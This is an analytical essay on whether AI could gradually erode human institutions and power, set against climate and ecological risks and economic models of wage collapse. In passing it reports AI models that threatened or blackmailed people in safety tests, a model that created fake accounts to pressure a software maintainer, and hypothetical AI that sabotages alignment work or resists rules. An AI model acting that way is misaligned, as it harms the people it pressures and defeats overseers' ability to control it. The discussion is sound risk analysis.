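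*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies would lose their power. There are perhaps a few dozen such people, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. AI could also help them reach agreements. The essay guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to let a well-aligned AI make a decision could be a serious mistake, like refusing to let a surgeon operate.

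Kulveit's main answer, in the comments, is that the argument assumes the AI serves particular people, whereas a government's AI systems would more likely serve the government as an institution. Presidents and chief executives already spend much of their time doing what their organisations require, and officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the government's AI instead served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

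Kulveit also doubts that people who hold power on paper will keep it in practice. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the monarch had a lot of say in collecting customs and could spend the money, but now has almost no say. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and the French Revolution killed Louis XVI. If AI followed that pattern, it would have to overthrow some governments by force before others surrendered peacefully, which sounds much more like a takeover.

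British history partly supports both sides. Parliament established its supremacy over the Crown by force in the seventeenth century, but some royal powers later lapsed through disuse. No monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708, and nobody fought a battle to end the practice. The power passed to people who had armies and money of their own, so the example is better evidence that an institution can keep a power formally while losing it in practice than that AI would be the one to gain it.

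Ideas also mattered, because some kings and aristocrats read writers who argued for limits on their power and were persuaded. A commenter suggests that AI could persuade people to give up power in the same way, but that it could also help groups that favour human control. In the commenter's view, the French court put up with Voltaire because few writers on its own side were as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, such a group might produce material as entertaining as its opponents' with one percent of the funding, and readers could choose the message they preferred. Kulveit would reply that those preferences come largely from culture.

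Even honest advice may not be enough. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* compares it to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Those reports describe dire consequences with strong scientific support, and governments still haven't done enough. The comparison is fair for voters but weaker for the powerful. When a government ignores a climate report, much of the harm falls on other countries and later generations, whereas a chief executive who ignores a warning about losing the company will personally suffer the loss.

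Some leaders might knowingly accept an eventual AI takeover. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a leader who agrees to one in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power first. Leaders who refused such deals would fall behind those who accepted them. Another co-author concedes that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asks why today's political leaders so regularly appoint bad advisers and listen to them.

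The most important disagreement here is probably about how much caution disadvantages a group against its competitors. For example, one of two equally rich groups might let AI run everything and grow by 30 percent a year, while the other keeps people in charge. If keeping people in charge costs the second group a tenth of its wealth once, and it then grows as fast as its rival, it permanently holds about 47 percent of their combined wealth. If caution instead slows its growth to 27 percent a year, its share falls to a third after 30 years and to 9 percent after a century.

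Sceptics expect aligning AI to be a one-off burden. Once an AI truly wants what its owners want, it can compete as hard as any other AI and let the owners decide later how to use the proceeds. Keeping the owners alive in the meantime would take few resources. Gradualists expect the burden to recur, because people would have to check each new system before trusting it, and rivals who skipped the checks would move faster. One co-author thinks this is the real weakness in the sceptics' case. Safe methods might exist but go unused because they make AI systems perform much worse.

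The helpful-adviser argument is a good reason to doubt that every human would lose power if alignment were solved, but a much weaker reason to think that most people would keep it. If a few dozen people kept control of the world's AI, a claimant at the benefits office would have no more chance of changing its rules than if the AI had taken over by itself.

### AI as a normal technology

Institutions may also have more time to adapt than the scenarios suggest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society about as profoundly and as slowly as electricity did. Researchers can invent a new method quickly, but companies then have to build useful products from it, and other organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The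 large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

Law and liability slow the adoption of AI further where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, which gives regulators, insurers and courts time to learn from small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and restrictions on what a system can do. They also expect a growing share of human work to be directing and checking AI.

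Some critics add that "general intelligence" is a misleading idea. They argue that ability comes in many kinds and that being good at one task doesn't make a machine good at the next, so there is no single scale on which AI could overtake people. The systems of 2026 contradict the strongest form of this claim, since the same general-purpose models write software and solve famous mathematical problems. But their abilities are still uneven, and people may remain necessary for the tasks that AI does poorly.

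AI's uneven ability is only partly reassuring, though. A benefits office needs only an AI that can process claims. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to improve that skill, and less reason to improve an AI's judgement about how a government might decay over 30 years. AI could therefore become good enough to replace caseworkers before it is good enough to warn of the consequences.

The argument about speed also has limits. AI has already spread quickly among individual users, although asking a chatbot a question is much easier than reorganizing a ministry around one. Mowshowitz stresses that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and cites a summary by Benjamin Todd that puts it at perhaps five to ten years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, it would take several times longer. But gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen through slow adoption,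 so a slower pace would delay it without ruling it out.

The precedents are weaker evidence than they seem because, as gradualists often point out, societies adapted to factories and electricity while they still needed human workers. The history therefore shows only that institutions can adapt when people have that leverage. A doubter can fairly answer that people will keep some of their leverage if work shifts towards supervising AI.

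The economist Tyler Cowen is confident for a different reason, which is that he thinks nobody will be united enough to push people aside. Any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but this rarely happens because society is too divided. AI systems in China and America are also unlikely to conspire with each other, so Cowen thinks "checks and balances forever" is the more likely result. Mowshowitz replies that the scenario doesn't involve a conspiracy, and that rivalry between humans has done little to help monkeys. If companies and governments have to give AI more control to keep up with one another, rivalry between AI systems is part of the problem, and people would have to unite to slow the transfer of control.

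Mowshowitz is right that Cowen's argument doesn't address the claim it is meant to rebut. But people, unlike monkeys, start out owning the companies and writing the laws, and the two sides disagree about whether people can use that initial advantage.

### Are the institutions themselves to blame?

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that the main weakness lies in human institutions, and that AI makes it impossible to ignore. The paper starts with language models that have threatened or blackmailed people in safety tests. Sornette and colleagues think the models learned this behavior from human records, which are full of treaties signed under threat and take-it-or-leave-it contracts, whereas many observers treat it as a malfunction. The paper places blackmail at the extreme end of a range that includes ordinary hard bargaining.

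Sornette and colleagues then apply the same reasoning to society. They argue that humanity has never had a consistent set of goals. It wants both economic growth and a stable climate, and both national independence and worldwide cooperation. In support, they cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Societies have lived with these contradictions because decisions were slow, information travelled slowly and trouble in one place often stayed there. Very capable AI would remove the delays and connect the parts of society more tightly, so old conflicts would become crises before institutions could adapt. They call this an endogenous shock, one that comes from inside the system.

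This argument mostly places the cause in institutions' existing flaws, and it doesn't refute the erosion of institutions by AI. The benefits office had a bad rule about missing documents before the software arrived, but clerks bent it for hard cases. Although the fault was in the rule, people lost their benefits because the software applied it every time. AI would be irrelevant only if the office would have failed them just as badly without it, and Sornette and colleagues don't claim that. They expect AI to turn problems that societies have survived for centuries into acute crises. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that AI may pursue bad incentives more effectively than people do.

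If the cause is institutional, making each AI system obey its user won't solve the problem. Sornette and colleagues recommend deliberately keeping some of the delays, for example by requiring several approvals before an AI system makes an irreversible decision, and limiting how quickly companies can deploy AI where safety is critical. They also want boundaries between systems, so that a failure in automated finance doesn't immediately disrupt the food supply.

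The case for inevitable crisis is weaker. Arrow's theorem applies equally to Denmark and to a failed state, so it can't explain why some institutions serve people far better than others. The paper's historical examples are also mixed. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. The slide ended after an automatic safeguard paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. Most of the losses reversed the same day, and regulators soon introduced new pauses in trading. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty contained the danger by judging that it was a false alarm. Fast automated systems helped create the danger in both cases. These examples support the advice to preserve delays, and suggest that institutions can learn to do so after a scare.

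Sornette and colleagues also acknowledge that powerful tools can make a society more equal when many people get them and compete over a fixed task. They expect the opposite in real economies and politics, where AI keeps creating new opportunities and a small group is usually first to exploit them. They estimate that a major global transition will come around 2050, give or take 20 years, but they base this on long-run trends in population, the economy and technology, so it provides little evidence about what AI in particular will do.

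### If a takeover comes first

Some people find gradual erosion plausible but still think others should work on something else. They think a sudden takeover or an AI-assisted coup will probably come first, and that humanity would have to survive that before slow decline became its main problem.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons for this ranking. The first is that slow problems leave more time to respond. People can watch institutions weaken, study the process and use better AI to help correct it, whereas by the time a takeover is obvious it may be too late, and whoever is behind it will fight back. The second is that gradual erosion is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but not hostile, and that state may not last. During the years erosion would take, companies could set millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were fairly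 trustworthy, they would make their successors more so. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would again be AI that seeks power. The essay allows that a middling level of misalignment might persist, for instance if alignment gets harder as AI systems take on more complicated work.

Mowshowitz agrees about the order. In "Phase 1", people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they reach "Phase 2", in which they have to stay in control of a world where AI outperforms them at nearly everything. But Mowshowitz thinks they would lose control by default.

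A risk that comes second can still be the larger one. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe in Phase 1. If Phase 2, once reached, carries a 50 percent chance of disempowerment, the overall chance of disempowerment there is 35 percent, higher than the risk from Phase 1. If it carries a 3 percent chance, the overall chance is about 2 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but the ranking depends much more on how dangerous Phase 2 is than on when it comes. 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the slow scenarios hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI, so even careful estimates of the two may overlap.

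One of Kulveit's co-authors also objects to the comparison itself, because a risk can be less likely than a takeover and still likely enough to deserve attention, especially when few people are working on it. And some of the work may be harder to do later. Mowshowitz likes the idea of asking a trustworthy AI how to prevent disempowerment, but warns that by the time one exists, people may have taken steps they can't undo, such as making the most powerful systems available to everyone. Much smaller steps could be hard to undo too. A law requiring benefits offices to keep human caseworkers would be easier to pass while the offices still employ them than after the last person who knew the job had retired.

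## How the scenario compares with climate and ecological risks

Like the gradual erosion of institutions, climate change gives people years of warning, and measures against it tend to be cheaper and easier early than late. Partly for this reason, writers who worry about institutional erosion often compare the two. In *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a newsletter from the American research organisation RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux says that AI might be a slow-moving catastrophe like climate change. He fears that AI "diminishes the institutions and agency we need to live meaningful lives".

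Kasirzadeh compares harms from AI to greenhouse gas emissions. Each emission seems minor, but together emissions can change the climate, perhaps irreversibly, and harms from AI could add up in the same way. Kasirzadeh draws a similar parallel with nuclear arsenals, in which each new weapon slightly raises the danger of war.

Ord, quoted by Kasirzadeh, contrasts nuclear weapons with climate change. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly after an unpredictable scientific breakthrough. A handful of powerful people control them, and they carry a small risk of sudden catastrophe. Climate change continues a centuries-long expansion of old technologies and comes from "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world". Some harm from it is certain, and the main question is how bad it will get. Kasirzadeh complains that nobody had applied this contrast to existential risks from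 AI.

A few companies build the strongest AI systems, as a few states build nuclear warheads. But millions of offices, firms and households decide how much to rely on AI, as they decide how much fossil fuel to use.

Climate change is a good counterexample to the idea that a catastrophe has to arrive quickly. But the comparison doesn't show that harms from AI accumulate, and the two cases differ a lot in that respect.

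### Testing the likeness

| | Climate change | Erosion of institutions by AI |
|---|---|---|
| What accumulates | Greenhouse gases, which add up wherever people emit them | Dependence, lost skills and distrust, which have no common unit |
| How people measure it | Thermometers, satellites and ice cores | Scattered indicators, such as workers' share of income |
| Delay before the harm | Decades to millennia | Unknown, perhaps years to decades |
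| Reversibility | Some losses, such as ice sheets, are practically permanent | People have rebuilt institutions before, but only institutions that needed them |
| Who gains | Fossil-fuel producers and the wealthiest consumers | AI companies, and often the organisations that adopt AI |
| Adapts to resistance | The climate doesn't, but companies do | Companies do, and AI systems might |
| Checks against data | Strong for the physics, weak for social collapse | Very few |

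Carbon dioxide emissions can be added together because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Harms from AI, such as a wrongly refused benefit and a fake video, have no common unit. Some may even offset others, as when a scandal over refused benefits leads to rules that prevent worse mistakes elsewhere. If anything accumulates as carbon dioxide does, it is probably dependence on AI, measured for example by the number of offices that could no longer do their work without it.

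*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, such as the existence of nuclear arsenals, while a step risk comes from a single transition. The paper treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as a step risk. Gradual erosion looks more like a state risk in which the condition worsens over time. For illustration, a 0.01 percent chance of irreversible failure each year adds up to about 1 percent over a century. If that annual chance grew by half every decade as dependence on AI deepened, the total would be about 11 percent.

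The two kinds of risk differ much more in how well they can be measured. The world was 1.55°C warmer in 2024 than the 1850–1900 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization figure in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). No comparable figure exists for the health of institutions. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other researchers to set critical thresholds, and the paper's graph of accumulating harm has no units on its time axis.

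The danger from climate change depends on more than temperature. Beard and Kemp (2024) argue in *Existential Change* that 3°C of warming could be manageable in a world with trusted institutions, equality and close cooperation between countries, but catastrophic in a world of conflict, inequality and distrust. Counting how many decisions AI makes might similarly misjudge the danger, which also depends on whether people can still overrule it.

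Climate change and the erosion of institutions by AI both involve a delay between the decision and the harm. In the Global Challenges Foundation report, the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit notes that the loss of the Greenland ice sheet would unfold over centuries and millennia, while politicians make the relevant decisions within election cycles. A benefits office that stops hiring caseworkers would see the effects sooner, but not immediately. The remaining staff could still handle difficult claims for some years, and the office would look as capable as ever until the last of them retired.

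It's hard to say whether a slow start makes a risk smaller. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that people may adapt more easily to gradual change but may also feel less need to.

The case for irreversibility is stronger for climate change than for institutional erosion. The West Antarctic ice sheet will probably be lost at about 2°C of warming, and cooling the planet back to its present temperature wouldn't restore it. Nothing in physics prevents people from restoring a court or a civil service, and many countries have done so after wars and dictatorships. But the institutions in those countries still depended on people, and institutions run by AI might not, so earlier recoveries may be a poor guide.

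The gains from burning fossil fuels are concentrated. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, reports that ten countries account for over 75 percent of historical emissions, and that the richest 1 percent emit more than twice as much as the poorest half of humanity. Kemp finds this hopeful, because governments can target a small group more easily. A few companies also dominate advanced AI, so governments might be able to target them in a similar way.

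But giving up some of AI's benefits may be harder than giving up coal. Kemp argues that most emissions cuts would be worth making anyway, since cleaner air saves many lives and renewable energy has become cheap. A household that switches from coal to wind power still gets its electricity, whereas a benefits office that keeps caseworkers alongside its software pays for both and may not need the caseworkers' judgement for years. Kemp does see benefits in developing AI more slowly, including less surveillance and disinformation, but these wouldn't lower the office's costs.

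### An opponent that responds

Beard and several colleagues argued in 2021 that a change poses a credible risk of global catastrophe only if it is too profound, too rapid or too complex for people to adapt to, or if it can work against their efforts. Baum thinks most of these conditions are too strict, because even a tiny chance of adapting would rule out a danger, and finds the last one ambiguous.

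An important difference is that a misaligned AI could respond to attempts to control it, while carbon dioxide doesn't change its behaviour when a government tries to reduce it. However, the companies that profit from fossil fuels do respond. Kemp describes how the industry funded scientists to create doubt, suppressed its own climate research and set up fake community groups. Campaigners against climate change have therefore faced intelligent opposition for decades, though from people rather than AI.

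AI companies could use the same methods against rules they disliked. AI systems might also resist the rules themselves, either to keep or gain influence, as Christiano's influence-seekers would, or because someone was blocking a task. The model that created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer in 2026 is a small example of the second kind. If such resistance became common, erosion by AI would be harder to stop than climate change in one respect, because inspectors would have to outwit the systems they were inspecting. If AI systems stayed obedient, the political problem would be much more like the one climate campaigners face.

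### How far data support the models

For about 40 years, climate scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord counts the narrower range as good news about existential risk because it makes extreme warming less likely.

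Ord separates two ways in which an estimate of risk can fall. People made the world safer by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. The narrower range of estimates for climate sensitivity showed only that the climate was probably never as sensitive as people had feared. The same distinction applies to AI. A law that keeps a human in charge of appeals would lower the risk of erosion, whereas a study that found little drift in automated offices would show that the risk had been lower all along. Researchers have produced little evidence of the second kind so far.

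Kemp reads the climate evidence less favourably than Ord does. The new range also rules out the lowest warming estimates, and Kemp puts the chance of 4.5°C or more of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 18 percent. Ord says that emissions are clearly not on the worst of the standard pathways. Kemp agrees that this pathway has become less likely, but says that total emissions up to 2023 had followed it more closely than any other. Both scholars can look up the numbers they disagree about, but nobody can yet do the same for institutional erosion.

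The contrast with AI is smaller where climate research deals with society. *The Limits to Growth*, a report from the 1970s, used a computer model in which continued growth in population and industry always ended in worldwide collapse. According to Kemp, the model fitted remarkably well when researchers compared it with new data about 30 years later. But those data covered only years of growth, so a model that predicted further growth instead of collapse could also have matched them. Kemp acknowledges that no evidence could confirm the collapse until it was under way.

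A fair comparison is between the erosion of institutions by AI and the social effects of climate change, since nobody has a tested model of either. AI researchers have to guess both what will put pressure on society and how society will respond, whereas climate researchers know the pressures quite precisely.

### From warming to collapse

One way scholars of catastrophic risk reason about the social half is to start, as Baum does, with uncertainty. A danger counts as a global catastrophic risk if there is a meaningful chance that its severity will exceed some threshold, and uncertainty about severity can increase that chance.

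Suppose the threshold for catastrophe is 100 on some scale of harm, and the best guess for a danger is 40. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the chance of passing 100 is about 0.13 percent. If people know less and the standard deviation is 40, the chance is about 6.7 percent, roughly 50 times higher, even though the best guess is the same.

Baum concludes that climate change belongs on the list of catastrophic risks until research rules it out. The same reasoning would put the erosion of institutions by AI on the list, since people know even less about it. However, it would also add almost any danger described vaguely enough, so it supports studying a danger but is a poor reason to rank it above others.

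Baum also objects to treating possible survival as likely. Ord observed that even with 20°C of warming, people could survive the heat in some coastal and high places. Baum replies that they might still fail to survive there, for example because the soil was poor. Optimists about institutions sometimes argue similarly that people could always take power back from AI, but a divided society might not use the means it had to do so.

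Kemp concentrates on extreme outcomes, or tail risks. A survey of IPCC authors found that over 60 percent expected warming of 3°C or more by the end of the century, yet fewer than 10 percent of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports were that high. Beard and Kemp suggest that extreme warming was neglected because the Paris Agreement drew attention to 1.5 and 2°C, extreme scenarios are harder to study, and scientists under attack from industry had reason to make cautious claims. They add that some researchers feared that frightening people would make them give up.

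AI research could neglect extreme outcomes for similar reasons. A laboratory can test within a week whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it can't test whether a country's courts will still work in 2045. Baum compares researchers who favour easy questions to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

### Death spirals

Beard and Kemp warn that environmental and social failures can reinforce each other in loops, which they and five colleagues named "global systems death spirals" in 2021. In the group's main example, warming and the loss of species damage harvests, and food shortages cause conflict and weaken governments. Governments in turmoil then stop protecting forests and fisheries, so more species disappear and harvests fall further. Eventually a shrinking society may lack the energy and resources to reverse the decline.

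The evidence for the separate links is uneven. Kemp finds evidence that climate change worsens conflict where governments are weak and ethnic divisions are deep, but nobody knows how this would change at much higher temperatures. Sceptics point out that farmers have kept raising crop yields during decades of warming. They expect hunger to come mainly from poverty and unequal access to food rather than from a collapse of the world's food supply.

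This disagreement closely resembles the one about AI. One side describes how each failure could cause the next, and the other asks why farmers, voters and traders wouldn't respond. A death spiral happens only if the harmful responses outweigh the helpful ones for a long time, and a diagram of the harmful ones isn't evidence of that.

History suggests that a society's condition matters as much as the size of the shock. The Mayan city-state of Caracol survived the first of two similar droughts with few signs of breakdown, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. According to Kemp, the main difference seems to be that war and inequality had divided the city by then.

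Caracol is only one city, and its story is memorable because it is so neat. *Navigating polycrisis*, a study of how past societies responded to environmental stress, criticises earlier research for focusing on a few well-known collapses. It also suggests that some apparent collapses may be useful adaptations, as when people abandon a system that no longer serves them. A broader set of cases would need to include societies that got through droughts so easily that little was written about them.

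Kemp concludes that no single hazard is an existential risk. In one of Kemp's imagined futures, set in 2075, AI's energy use has helped to push warming to 4°C, and deepfakes have made disinformation widespread. Western countries spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which causes international tension and then a nuclear war. The war stops the spraying, so the warming that the particles had offset arrives within decades and makes conditions worse for the survivors.

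Spraying aerosols to cool the planet would hide how much the temperature depended on the spraying. While it continued, the temperature would look fine, and people would have less reason to deal with greenhouse gases. A short backlog at a benefits office that uses AI could similarly hide the loss of trained staff, though the office could at least call back retired caseworkers if it acted soon enough.

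### One scheme for both dangers

*Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) puts climate change and AI into a single framework. It uses the biological idea of an evolutionary trap, in which behaviour that used to help an animal starts to harm it. Seabirds, for instance, eat floating plastic because they can't tell it from food. The paper identifies 14 human practices that began as useful, could harm well-being worldwide, and become hard to abandon.

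In the paper's scheme, a trap has four phases: people start doing something new, it spreads around the world, its harms stay hidden for a time, and finally something makes it very hard to stop. "Overshoot", with climate change as the example, is already in the last phase, while "technological autonomy" is in the second or third. The paper describes technological autonomy as the danger that automation will "backfire if systems become misaligned to human needs", which covers both misaligned AI and misaligned institutions.

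Climate change could become hard to reverse by passing a natural tipping point, whereas the danger with AI is that it becomes permanent, because people seldom uninvent a technology. Permanence is the weaker obstacle, since people can keep a technology and still use less of it. Nobody has uninvented nuclear weapons, but the number of warheads fell for decades after 1986. People may likewise keep AI permanently but decide to use it less in courts.

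The researchers also judged how each trap affects the others. They found that 45 percent of these interactions make the affected trap worse and only 3 percent make it better. Technological autonomy is one of four traps that each worsen eight others, along with global division, short-term thinking and overconsumption.

The method was likely to produce alarming percentages like these. Three of the paper's authors scored the interactions using expert judgement, and every item was listed because it could do harm. The list left out cheap solar panels, vaccines and a free press, so their good effects couldn't be counted. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their assessment a first step. It supports the claim that the two dangers could share a structure more strongly than the claim that they will worsen each other.

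### What the rankings rank

In the best-known comparison of these dangers, Ord estimated in 2020 that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century was about 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. By these estimates, unaligned AI is 100 times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe.

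Ord's figures are personal judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning not to treat them as "completely objective". Ord meant them to show only the right order of magnitude. In 2024 Ord thought the climate risk had fallen, the nuclear risk had risen and the evidence on AI was mixed, but that none of the three risks had changed enough to alter the rounded figures.

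Kemp calls the climate figure "largely baseless", arguing in part that even the best forecasters do poorly on political events more than a year away. Kemp also objects that Ord mostly asked whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, rather than whether it could help cause extinction through war or famine. If this second objection is right, it also applies to AI, because an estimate that considered only a takeover would miss whatever AI contributed by weakening governments.

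Ord's figure for AI also doesn't separate gradual erosion from other dangers, and nobody has a good estimate of erosion's share. If it made up a tenth of the risk, erosion would be ten times as likely as a climate catastrophe to ruin humanity's future; at a hundredth, the two would be equally likely to do so.

More recent comparisons come from institutions and tend not to give exact odds. A RAND assessment (2024), sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, examined six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, pandemics, and supervolcanoes. RAND found that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The chapter on AI covers the disruption of governance and economic systems and the disempowerment of humanity, so the assessment includes institutional erosion as part of AI risk but does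 not rank it separately.

A commentary on a website of the American think tank AEI stresses that the RAND report doesn't class climate change as an existential risk, and quotes its finding that the effects are local and regional. Kemp and Baum would probably answer that local disasters can spread through food prices, migration and war. Kasirzadeh makes the same argument about local failures of AI.

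The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report lists five dangers: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. It doesn't list institutional erosion by AI. The foundation counts an event or process as a global catastrophic risk only if it could kill much of the world's population, on more than one continent. Slow processes can therefore qualify, but a population's loss of all influence over its government would not if people still lived safely and comfortably. A collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes would qualify.

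The omission therefore reflects the Foundation's definition more than the likelihood of erosion. Whether AI appears worse than climate change on a list depends on which outcomes the list covers, and most lists cover deaths better than loss of control.

### When the dangers meet

Ranking AI-driven institutional erosion against climate and ecological risks also overlooks that they could occur together. Suppose a flood destroys 50,000 homes in a region where software decides benefit claims. Many of the victims have lost their papers, so the software rejects their claims, and no caseworker is left to make an exception. People would be denied help when they most needed it, and some would stop trusting the government's advice about the next flood.

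Governments need working institutions both to prevent climate change and to cope with it. The Global Challenges Foundation says that a lack of institutional capacity already makes it harder for many countries, especially poorer ones, to adapt and to give up fossil fuels. It also criticises governments for handling climate policy separately from food, energy and finance. If AI weakened ministries further, it could raise climate risk even if it produced no emissions itself. It could also lower that risk by helping understaffed ministries forecast floods or check companies' emissions, so the effect depends on how governments use it.

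Repeated disasters add pressure in the other direction by using up money and staff. A government that can't rebuild an office after a storm may replace it with software, and few people will object during an emergency. Beard and Kemp warn more generally about response risks, where the response to a danger causes harm of its own. Leaders may use a real danger to justify emergency powers and protect themselves from scrutiny. The warning also applies to laws against dangerous AI. A government that monitored every powerful computer to prevent a takeover could end up with the kind of control over its citizens that critics of gradual erosion fear.

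AI also affects the environment directly. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment funded by the German government, reports that Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable energy. Microsoft reported a 29 percent rise since 2020, largely because of new buildings and equipment for AI. The assessment also cites a McKinsey forecast that global demand for data-centre capacity will roughly triple between 2023 and 2030, with AI accounting for about 70 percent of it.

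Schön and colleagues are more concerned with indirect effects, which arise when other industries adopt AI. One is the rebound effect. If AI makes a delivery cheaper and more fuel-efficient, people may order so many more deliveries that total fuel use rises. Another is path dependence, in which early investments make later changes expensive. A city that builds gas power stations for its data centres will have a reason to keep burning gas for decades.

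The assessment traces these risks to concentrated power, weak regulation, market pressure and systems that outsiders can't inspect. Kulveit and colleagues blame much the same conditions for gradual disempowerment. These shared conditions could create a loop in which large AI companies weaken environmental rules, the damage strains governments, and strained governments buy more AI. Each step is plausible, but nobody has measured the loop as a whole.

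The assessment rests on a selective review of published work and on six interviews, two for each of its case studies on farming, oil and gas, and waste. It deliberately focuses on risks, so it doesn't calculate whether AI will prevent more emissions than it causes, and it acknowledges that it may seem pessimistic about technology.

The proposals are still useful for both problems. Companies would publish standard figures on environmental effects, and independent experts would verify them. A regulator would need enough trained staff to check the figures without relying on the companies' own AI.

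## Will growth push people out of the economy?

The economic case for worry combines five assumptions about growth, and a person can accept some of them without the rest:

1. AI systems keep getting more capable.
2. They replace workers more than they help them.
3. They can eventually do almost every task the economy needs.
4. Income leaves human hands, so that AI systems decide how to spend it.
5. All this happens faster than people can adapt, for example by learning new work or spreading ownership.

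The scenarios differ in how many of these they need.

| | Parasitic AI | People's share shrinks | People can't meet basic needs | Harms accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| AI replaces more than it helps | In key posts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Almost every task | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Income leaves human hands | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change outruns adaptation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

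Christiano's influence-seekers need to hold only the positions that society can't do without. Kasirzadeh's collapse includes mass unemployment, but cyberattacks and distrust could cause the collapse while most people still have jobs. The whole list matters mainly for gradual disempowerment, both relative and absolute. Even there, a small elite could push everyone else out of the economy while all income still went to humans.

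*Gradual Disempowerment* points out that employers pay payroll taxes on workers and must follow minimum wage and safety rules, while AI systems carry few such costs. A company may therefore replace a worker with AI even if the worker would do the job equally well for the same price before tax.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) show how the same process could first enrich workers and then impoverish them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. Their model divides all work into small tasks. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, only people can do the rest, and that level rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others.

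Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the quantity of machines and L the number of workers. Labour is scarce as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

While this holds, people do only the tasks that machines can't, and a worker earns more than a machine. Automating another task raises output, because plentiful machines take over from scarce workers, and this makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. Wages therefore rise at first, then fall as the crowding outweighs the gain. Past the threshold, some people have to do work that machines could do equally well, so no worker can earn more than a machine.

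Korinek and Suh plot an example with ten units of machinery per worker and tasks that complement one another strongly. Their formula gives these values, with output and wages measured against what a worker produces without machines:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
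| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise without interruption until machines can do about 82 percent of tasks. By the time machines can do 91 percent, wages have fallen 85 percent from their peak, even though people are still needed for the remaining tasks and output has never fallen.

The example holds the number of machines fixed. In simulations that let people save and build more machines, Korinek and Suh still find that if AI learns to do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then crash before the 20 years are up. If it takes only five years, they crash after about three. The economy afterwards grows by 18 percent a year. The 5- and 20-year timelines come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the timing of the crash depends on that guess.

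The outcome in the model is far from disempowerment. A single representative household does all the work and owns all the machines, so it gets much richer even as its wages collapse. Real households own very unequal amounts of machinery, so the harm from collapsing wages depends on who owns the machines.

### What would reverse the collapse

Whether wages keep rising depends on how fast tasks are automated compared with how fast machines are built. If some tasks are always too complex to automate, wages can grow forever, provided that the share of tasks left to people doesn't shrink too quickly. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, that share can shrink by up to 18 percent a year. Wages grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 percent a year, so moderate automation is better for workers than very slow or very fast automation.

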